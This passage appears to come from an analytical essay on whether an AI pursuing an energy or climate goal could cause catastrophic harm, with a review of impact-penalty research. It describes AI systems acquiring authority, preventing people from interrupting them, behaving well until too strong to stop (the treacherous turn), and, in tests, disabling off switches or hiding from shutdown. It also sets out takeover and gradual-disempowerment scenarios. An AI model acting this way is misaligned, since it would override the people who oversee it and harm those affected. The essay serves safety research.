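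Metal supplies would limit particular designs. Supplying an average of 1 petawatt from solar power takes about 5 petawatts of panels, because panels average about a fifth of their rated power over a year. At roughly 3 tonnes of copper per megawatt, they would need 15 billion tonnes of copper, about 15 times the world's known reserves. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Panels also use silver, which is even scarcer than copper, but manufacturers are already working on replacing it with copper.

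Mining for such a project could still ruin a lot of land. If aluminium replaced two-thirds of the copper, supplying the remaining 5 billion tonnes from ore containing 0.5 per cent copper would require digging up a trillion tonnes of rock. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that minerals would not prevent very fast growth, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output and even large increases in its cost would change little. The exception is cheap oil, which would run out once the economy had grown several times over.

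### How fast an automated economy could double

The dates in the earlier table depend mostly on the growth rate, and there is a reason for including the "one doubling a year" column. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to do all the mental work people do could also operate robots. A new factory today is of little use without workers. If factories can also make robot workers, most of their output can go into building more factories.

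Binder estimated that an economy could double in size roughly every year if robots and chips replaced human labour. The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry uses. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, electricity and furnaces, and making furnaces takes steel. Binder applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can expand using only its own products.

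Construction delays lengthen the economy's doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If only half of the output is reinvested, the economy doubles every 20 months. If it also did without fossil fuels, the doubling time at today's costs would be closer to two years than one. The calculation assumes 2017 technology, which Binder considers conservative because engineers designed those production methods around human workers.

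The first doublings would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If it then doubled every one to two years, it would reach 100 times today's level about 11 to 15 years after the start. Nobody has shown that total energy use would grow at the same rate as electricity generation.

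Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimate faster growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how quickly robots could pay for more robots, and concludes that the robot population could double in months. It treats this as a cautious estimate of the early growth rate. Its estimate of the peak rate draws on fruit flies, which show how fast a complex machine can copy itself under good conditions. If robots could copy themselves as fast, industry might double in days or weeks.

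Unlike fruit flies, which find their food ready-made, factories would have to build their own power supply. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, another Forethought publication, objects that this sets a longer minimum doubling time for factories that run on solar panels. If a panel takes a year to produce the energy that went into making it, the stock of panels would take about eight months to double, even if all their energy went into making more. Less energy-intensive manufacturing or fusion could shorten this, but the fruit-fly comparison is much weaker evidence than Binder's tables.

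*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a condition for such growth to happen at all. If each robot's work adds r new robots a year and a share δ of the stock retires each year, production sustains itself only if

(r/δ) e^(Ka) > 1,

where a is the number of robots and K describes how a larger stock affects production. If robots last five years on average, δ is 0.2. With r at 0.9 and K at zero, the stock grows at 70 per cent a year and doubles in about one year. With r at 0.15 it shrinks, however many robots people build to start it off. K is positive if experience makes robots cheaper to build and negative if materials become scarce, in which case growth eventually levels off.

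People could measure the quantities in this condition in a real robot industry, so they would know before the growth became dramatic whether robots were close to replacing themselves.

#### The case for slower growth

*AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1*, a post in the series behind Binder's article, acknowledges that most economists expect far less from AI. They predict a few percentage points of extra growth at best, similar to the effect of earlier technologies. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will ever do all human work, as Binder assumes it will.

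*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if some physical tasks cannot easily be automated. It calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing, the economy still needs human labour.

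Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the rest by then.

A bottleneck that limited growth to 20-fold could keep the planet from overheating without protecting its farmland. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach 380 terawatts and add at most about 0.75 watts of heat per square metre, a fifth of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. But solar farms producing that much power would cover 19 million square kilometres, more than all the world's cropland.

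Electricity use currently shows little sign of explosive growth. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* forecasts that world electricity use will grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027. At that rate it would double in about 19 years. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and that of AI-focused data centres by 50 per cent. Companies are spending enormous sums, but shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, along with local opposition to new sites, are limiting growth. Estimates in the IEA's April publication put the effect of AI-driven economic growth on world energy demand at only 1 to 4 per cent by 2035.

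These figures describe an economy run by people, so they are a poor guide to one that could make its own workers. Binder's tables do cover that kind of economy. But according to the person who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum, the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because an input-output table can show that steel, robots and electricity are enough to make more of each other, while a real build-out would also need land, permits and owners willing to invest.

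The fourth premise requires only that this be possible, though, and it holds even if growth is much slower than Binder's. An economy that doubled every five years would produce 100 times as much in about 33 years. At 2.3 per cent a year, the same growth would take two centuries, which would give people plenty of time to change course if they still could.

### Better efficiency and industry in space

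Efficiency gains delay these limits without removing them. Ember, an energy think tank, writes in the Energy Institute's review that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Eliminating this waste would cut the energy needed for a given output to a third. That would delay the limits by about 48 years if energy use grew 2.3 per cent a year, but by only about 19 months if it doubled every year.

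Further large gains in energy efficiency would be hard to find in heavy industry. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for making a metal from its ore, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that bulk industrial processes are already fairly close to such limits. Computing has much more room to improve. The energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least ten-fold a year, according to the IEA, but data centres still use more electricity each year because people give AI more and harder tasks.

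A planner with a fixed demand to meet would build fewer power stations as appliances became more efficient, but one that maximises output would use the saved energy to produce more. Zhu and Zhu warn that AI could speed up this rebound in energy use, because automated industry can expand without waiting for human decisions.

Moving industry into space would help far more, because heat released in orbit mostly stays off the planet. A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so the equipment would need large radiators. An ideal radiator at 27°C, emitting from both sides, sheds about 900 watts per square metre of panel, so a gigawatt needs just over a square kilometre. That is large for a spacecraft, but much smaller than the roughly 50 square kilometres of farmland needed to generate a gigawatt of solar power on the ground.

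Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that expanding energy use from the Earth's limits to the Sun's whole output would allow another 133 years of growth at 15 per cent a year. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has an interest in such an expansion, but the arithmetic is sound. The danger to the Earth would be greatest while an AI's factories, launch sites and mines were still on the ground.

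To avoid warming the Earth, the energy also has to stay in space. Balbi and Lingam point out that collectors beaming power down would add heat that would otherwise have missed the planet. A grid planner whose customers live on the ground would have to beam it down. Each petawatt delivered this way would warm the surface as much as a petawatt from fusion plants, though it would take much less farmland than solar panels on the ground.

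## How much control the agent would need

An AI building a petawatt of power stations would need sites, permits, money and workers, and for now it would have to get nearly all of these from people. The argument's fifth premise is that the agent has enough control authority, meaning power to act without approval, and that nobody stops it in time. This authority is separate from intelligence, since even a thermostat has complete authority over one boiler, while a brilliant system that only answers questions has hardly any.

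### From advice to automated industry

| Control authority | What the agent can do without approval | Harm it could cause | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend plans | Whatever people approve by mistake | Anyone who has to approve the plan |
| Operation of one system | Run an existing grid or aerosol fleet | A long blackout or a regional drought | The operators |
| Purchasing and construction | Buy land, sign contracts, hire builders | Dammed rivers and lost farmland | Regulators, courts, banks and sellers |
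| Command of automated industry | Direct mines, factories and robots that build more of each other | Worldwide loss of farmland, then overheating | Governments, perhaps only by force |
| Ability to prevent interruption | Keep people from cutting off its power, money or access | Any of the above, after people object | Possibly nobody |

An AI with any of the other kinds of authority could also be able to stop people from interrupting it. An AI that ran a single aerosol fleet and could keep people from grounding it might do more damage than one that ran hundreds of factories that people could shut down.

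Some harms require little authority. In 2012 a small company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off Canada from a chartered fishing boat, and most of the world heard about it months later. An AI with a carbon goal and a budget could charter a boat and do the same. To change a whole ocean, it would need far more ships, and people would have much more time to notice them.

An AI that officially only gives advice may have more control than its operators think. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes what a system is permitted to do from what it can cause, and points out that human approval protects people only if the reviewers have enough information, skill and time, and can refuse in practice. If a grid operator must approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, each gets about 29 seconds, and the AI is close to running the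 grid.

Operators can also expand a system's authority gradually. A utility might let an AI order spare transformers, find that it does this well, and later let it buy land. Each extension could be sensible, and the AI would not have to break any rule to get it. Agents can also take access that nobody gave them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so the limits set at the start of a project may not hold a year later.

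### How quickly people would have to act

People can prevent an irreversible harm if

t_notice + t_decide + t_stop < t_irreversible,

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out. The term on the right is the time until the harm can no longer be undone.

Suppose an AI uses a fleet of aircraft to inject sulphur dioxide only in the northern hemisphere, which caused drought in the Sahel in climate simulations. Injecting 5 million tonnes a year would take about 550 flights a day carrying 25 tonnes each, so the programme would be obvious. The drought would take longer to recognise. In the simulations, the Sahel had below-normal rain in 22 per cent of years without injection and 88 per cent with it. If each year were independent of the last, the probability of three dry years in a row would be about 1 per cent without injection and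 68 per cent with it. But droughts tend to persist for years, so scientists might want more evidence than three dry years.

Governments might then argue for another five years. Grounding the aircraft would take a day, and the droplets would fall out of the air within a year or two, so the rain could return about ten years after the first flight. People might have starved by then, but the rainfall would probably recover.

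The longer people wait, though, the more the temperature would rebound after a sudden stop. The planet is warming by roughly 0.25°C a decade, so aerosols that cancelled all of that warming would be masking 0.25°C after ten years and 1.25°C after 50. People who still controlled the fleet could avoid the rebound by reducing the flights slowly, and could end the drought sooner by moving some flights south.

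A self-replicating process, such as robot factories that build more robot factories, leaves much less room for delay. If it doubles every d years, the time left after people notice it is

d × log₂(critical size / size when noticed),

where the critical size is the size at which the harm becomes irreversible.

| Doubling time | Time left if people notice at 1% of critical size | Time left if they notice at 10% |
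|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33 years | 17 years |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | 6.6 weeks | 3.3 weeks |

Suppose governments need two years to agree on a response and carry it out. If the industry doubles in size every year, they have to start before it reaches a quarter of its critical size. Monthly doubling would lower that threshold to one 17-millionth of the critical size, when the industry might be a single workshop.

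At the slower rates, agreeing that there was a danger would be harder than noticing the growth. If the danger is that solar farms cover all the world's farmland, 1 per cent of the critical size is about 480,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Spain. People would see solar farms on that scale but might not agree that they were dangerous, especially if the farms had made electricity very cheap.

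Stopping part of a process is also less effective if the process copies itself. Grounding half of an aerosol fleet roughly halves its effect while those aircraft stay on the ground. Destroying 99 per cent of a self-replicating industry sets it back by only 6.6 doublings, unless people also stop the remainder from growing.

Even a working off switch may not be enough to control an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system is harder to stop when important functions depend on it and nothing independent can replace it. A government might not dare to switch off an AI that runs the power grid, for fear of losing power in winter. Spare generators would help, but extra copies of the AI would make it harder to shut down.

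### One AI with a decisive advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. An AI with such a lead could take what it needed and prevent anyone from interrupting it.

The argument depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. The leader is only 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom thought that an AI able to improve its own design might advance so fast that no rival could catch up. It could then turn its lead into power through hacking, persuasion and new inventions. It might also behave well until it was too strong to stop, which Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*, so good conduct in its early years would be weak evidence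 that it was safe.

One objection is that several developers might stay close in capability, with AI systems that could detect and resist each other's attacks. Another is that thinking faster does not make concrete set faster, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Sienicki and Sienicki separate intelligence from resources, authority and the ability to coordinate with others, so an AI could be the best engineer in the world and still lack the money and permission to build anything.

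Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise the more general belief that superintelligence would overcome every organisational and legal obstacle. They call this belief technological determinism and note that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics share it. The criticism is fair when applied to arguments that treat intelligence as a kind of magic, but people already use persuasion and fraud to get round some of these obstacles.

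These objections make a decisive advantage less likely, but the fifth premise doesn't require one. An AI needs only enough power to do the harm before people stop it. If a government supported an aerosol programme and defended its airfields, the AI running the programme would not have to overpower anyone. Many copies of one moderately capable system might also achieve together what no single copy could. Rival AIs would protect people only if some of them had a reason to. If every developer left farmland out of its system's objective, the systems might compete to build on it.

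### Gans's case for an AI that holds back

The economist Joshua Gans has argued that an AI might choose not to seek the power to take resources by force. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Humans have strengths s from 0, the weakest, to 1, the strongest, and those of strength s hold resources f(s). An AI starts with no strength and no resources. Reaching strength y costs it c(y), so it is left with

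∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

The integral is the total resources owned by humans weaker than y. Suppose that resources are spread evenly, with f(s) = 1, so the total is 1. If c(y) = y²/4, each increase in strength gains more resources than it uses, and the AI takes everything. It uses a quarter of this for its own strength and has 0.75 left for its goal. If c(y) = y², the AI does best by stopping at y = 0.5. It takes everything from the weaker half of humanity, uses half of that for its strength and has 0.25 left.

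The AI also has to draw on resources it has already taken for each increase in strength, so the first increase must require almost none. Gans notes that philosophers usually assume the AI begins by persuading people or trading services with them.

So far the model supports the usual story about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, it must switch on an AI whose goal is to accumulate power. That AI would be stronger than its creator and would want the same resources, so the paperclip AI would face the same problem that people face when they build a paperclip AI. The paperclip AI would end up with no resources and no paperclips, so it would never switch the other AI on.

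The agent can still safely create an AI that specializes in research, because a research AI has no power of its own and the agent can withhold resources from it. Gans concludes that such AIs would have to get everything through voluntary trade.

The paperclip AI could try giving its specialist a better goal, such as "get resources and hand them over". Gans argues that the specialist could never be quite sure it had enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep accumulating. This applies Bostrom's argument about an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips to a problem the AI itself would face. But if such an agent can have a penalty for using extra resources, the specialist could have one too, and a superintelligence might be better than people at designing it.

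Gans also acknowledges that the argument is weaker if an AI can improve itself as a single system while keeping its original goal, because it then doesn't have to create a specialist and may take everything. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this. An AI might also copy itself. A copy with exactly the same objective would have no conflict with the original, which would remove the reason for holding back.

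The proof also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose a paperclip AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources through trade, and a specialist could get it the rest. If the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, creating the specialist is worthwhile if the specialist has more than a 1 per cent chance of obeying. An AI that had half of the world's resources would need a chance of more than 50 per cent, so the AIs with the fewest resources would be the most willing to take the risk.

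Finally, people may themselves build an AI that specialises in power over people. Armies and police forces already specialise in this, and some will use AI. Gans's argument gives an AI grid planner a reason not to create a stronger AI, but that doesn't protect anyone if a government puts the planner in charge of both power stations and soldiers.

### Machines that outbid people

Land and water could also run out without any AI seizing them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which nearly everyone dies as an unintended side effect of industrial progress. In this story, language models take over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some countries give the robots legal rights like those of humans because they are good company and argue well for their own rights.

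In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become most of the world's producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Most of them starve within a few years of the end of farming.

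Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility that people can avoid. Its dates seem much too early for such large changes in the law. In the story, machines intentionally kill the humans who turn to violence, but most people die from hunger and pollution, which don't require a plan to harm anyone.

The farmland step is more economically realistic than it may appear. At 20 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar farm produces about 1,750 megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $52,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of wheat brings in about $800. Most of the solar income pays for the panels, but developers can often still offer farmers several times the usual rent. Solar farms haven't replaced agriculture because people need a limited amount of electricity, which a fairly small area can supply. If machines came to use most of the electricity, demand might have no such limit.

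No single buyer would have to dominate the land market. If 10,000 machine-run companies each bought 4,800 square kilometres, about the area of Trinidad, together they would own all the world's farmland. Each would own only 0.01 per cent of it, so a competition authority would find no monopoly. The companies would not have to be superintelligent, only able to run a solar farm and sell the power.

Critch told a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, forming a *production web* that no longer needs human workers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. By the time people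 agree there is a problem, they depend on these companies for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and, much less plausibly, atmospheric oxygen then run out.

In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax theirs. Critch argues that competition produces the same result regardless of who takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting one company's AI may therefore change very little, because a competitor will take its place.

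*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of story into a general argument. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, states and companies will have less reason to look after them.

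Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford necessities, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. The process could look like success for years. In their simplified model, wages rise at first as machines make the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete.

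Voters could still intervene by protecting farmland or taxing machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that rich companies would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. This is plausible, but these pressures would have to succeed nearly everywhere. A few large countries that kept their farmland could feed many people if they could defend their borders. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

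Gradual loss of control requires a different remedy from a single runaway system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a process involving many agents and no single decisive event. According to the paper, much of the work of preventing harm lies outside the AI systems, in how society adopts them and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

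### Buying land or taking it

Trade has obvious advantages for an AI. A seller hands over land with its deeds, roads and water rights, while a thief has to guard it. The 2016 model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares has no preference for theft, so its agent would also trade if that left it with more resources than taking them would. Roughly, the agent buys if

P < F + qL,

where P is the price, F is the cost of seizing and guarding the land, q is the chance that people successfully retaliate, and L is what the agent would then lose, including future trade.

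Suppose the land costs $100 million, seizing it would cost $20 million, and retaliation would cost the agent $1 billion. If the chance of retaliation is 30 per cent, theft has an expected cost of $320 million, so the agent buys the land. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to $70 million and the agent steals it. An AI that grew stronger while institutions stayed the same could therefore trade honestly for years and then start stealing.

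Gans concludes that as long as AIs have to trade, they cannot make humans worse off. That is true of people who sell voluntarily, but their sales can still hurt others. If an AI buys the farms around a town, the farmers may become rich while everyone else in the town pays more for food. The AI might also drain a river that nobody owns.

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time. Economists often conclude from this principle, called *comparative advantage*, that people will always have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of ten people, nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents an hour for the same work.

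Food could become far more expensive. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. If demand for land to hold machines raised rents to $5,000 a hectare per year, the land that feeds one person would cost $1,000 a year, nearly the whole income of the world's poorest people. At $50,000 a hectare, it would cost $10,000, more than many people earn. Better yields would reduce these figures, and factories might eventually make food with very little land.

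Owning a share of cropland could protect people if their wages did not. If everyone had an equal share of the rent from cropland, each person's share would exactly cover the rent on a fifth of a hectare, however high rents rose. Voluntary trade does not by itself create equal shares, so governments would have to arrange them, probably before machines had more influence over governments than voters did.

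### Slow institutions and limited models

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by what AI can do. In medicine, for example, an AI might design new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the three, similarly argued that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety matters. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current AI can do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests.

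The cautious use of AI in electricity grids supports their view. If it takes decades for people to let AI systems buy land and build, they will have many chances to notice mistakes with smaller systems. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI that runs a grid takes control of the world within a few months.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the gradual stories, which require only that adoption continue. Companies that delayed automation for 30 years could still end up in a production web. The extra time would help only if people used it to change the rules. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms of institutions rather than waiting for things to work out, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

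Sienicki and Sienicki agree that institutions can adapt, as they did to aviation and nuclear power, but warn that institutions may improve and still fall behind. They also demand that pessimists give separate evidence for each thing a catastrophe requires, which are an initial failure, a way for it to spread, and safeguards that fail to contain it. Anyone predicting permanent loss must also explain why survivors could not recover. The solar-farm stories explain fairly well how farmland could shrink, but they are less convincing about why nobody, in any country, could take the land back once food became scarce.

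The direct evidence about current models is moderately reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers harm from misaligned models, whose goals or behaviour conflict with what their developers intended. It judges safeguards likely to prevent known misalignment inside the company from causing a catastrophe, including an irreversible one. It considers severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment very unlikely, but rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

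Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these claims for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

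If risk is low because models have limited capability, it may not stay low, since developers are trying to make them more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data and again found that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

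## Designs that limit side effects

Researchers have proposed four broad remedies for an objective that leaves something out: penalise the agent for changing the world, keep it from optimising too hard, set limits it may not cross, or leave it uncertain about what people want.

### Charging the agent for its impact

An *impact penalty* takes points away from an agent for changing the world, whatever the change is, so designers don't have to list every river and fishery. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

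score = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline).

The baseline is a reference state of the world, d measures how far the current state is from it, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure distance by the possibilities that an action closes off. Their formula for *relative reachability* is

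d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states s. R(b, s) says how easily the agent could get from the baseline b to s, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1, and R(c, s) says the same for the current state c. If there are 100 possible states and flooding a valley puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. A simpler measure asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred.

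*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at goals instead of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. It loses points for any action a that changes how well it could pursue them:

score = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅).

R(a) is the task reward, Qᵢ(a) is the best result the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) is the best result after doing nothing.

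Suppose a grid planner can flood a valley for hydropower or put solar panels on roofs. The auxiliary goals are farming, fishing and forestry, and if the planner does nothing, it will still be able to score 10 on each.

| Plan | Task reward | Farming | Fishing | Forestry | Penalty (before λ) | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flood the valley | 1.0 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 15/30 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
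| Panels on roofs | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1/30 = 0.03 | 0.77 |

Without a penalty, the planner floods the valley. Once λ exceeds about 0.43, it chooses the roofs until λ reaches 24, when doing nothing becomes the best option.

The auxiliary goals in this example resemble things that people need, but they don't have to. Turner and colleagues picked them at random in small grid worlds, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that different goals tend to depend on the same things. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor.

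The formula also penalizes the agent for becoming *better* at the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues included this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hides from the people coming to switch it off can still pursue many goals, whereas after a shutdown it could pursue none, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, some agents that were penalized only for losses disabled their off switch. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalizes only negative changes, which avoids this problem but seems to give up the protection against hiding.

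### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. But the world also changes by itself, and the agent can avoid penalties by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. An AI with a climate goal and this baseline might try to stop rivers from changing course or towns from growing.

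Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent is then not penalized for natural changes, but it may undo its own good work. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, it puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a climate system that saved a forest from a deadly heatwave could, once rewarded for the cooling, improve its score by killing the forest.

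The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing it later. In the grid-world tests, this baseline worked well with both relative reachability and attainable utility. To detect delayed harm, the agent also has to simulate what happens after each choice.

This baseline can remove good incentives along with the bad ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

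Doing nothing also has to be safe, and for many machines it isn't. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that the least disruptive choice for a self-driving car might be calculated as letting go of the wheel. A grid controller that stopped balancing supply and demand could cause a blackout, and an aerosol fleet that stopped flying could cause rapid warming. The agent might also cause harm by acting and not be penalized, because the penalty excludes damage that would have followed from doing nothing. If grounding the aerosol fleet would ruin a harvest, a flight plan that ruined the same harvest would incur no penalty for it. Designers could use a better default, such as continuing yesterday's flight plan, but they would have to know that it was safe.

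### Tests of impact penalties

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, was the main early test of whether such penalties work outside tiny worlds. It builds on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward, but a separate side-effect score measures how much it has disturbed them. Agents trained only on the reward did the tasks well but caused a lot of damage.

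Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using one auxiliary goal that a neural network generated from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% of the usual amount | Higher |
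| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This was a good result for its time, because nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered. But the damage never fell to zero, and even a quarter of the usual damage would be too much if the green cells stood for fisheries. An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did less damage in two of the tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

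The strength of the penalty also mattered. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving. In the earlier grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Finishing earned 1 point but ended the run, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and so incurred the full penalty of λ.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language models and let λ adjust itself. In place of auxiliary goals, several smaller models score each possible action on qualities such as honesty and harm prevention. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the scores for a cautious default action. After each step, the software changes λ to

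λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm that the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady at one violation in ten steps.

Overman and Bayati tested this in text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions. In one game, an agent without a penalty had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned 54 points. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the agent earned slightly more points. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent, but the agent earned only 39.5 points, not much more than the 35 earned by always taking the safest action.

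The method learns from violations after they happen, so it suits frequent, minor harms. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It also assumes that the default action does no harm, which raises the baseline problem again.

### When the task is to change the planet

For most tasks, a large change to the rest of the world is a sign that something has gone wrong, but a climate goal requires a large change. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalizing an AI if switching it on changes their likely values. Any system that cooled the planet would affect the weather in Dhaka and everywhere else, so it would be penalized even if it did the job perfectly.

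Suppose a careful plan and a harmful plan both cool the planet, and the cooling itself brings a penalty of 0.6. The harmful plan also ruins a fishery, which adds 0.1 to its penalty. Because the harmful plan is cheaper, it earns a reward of 1.0, while the careful plan earns 0.8.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty (before λ) | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 1.4 | Score with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
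| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
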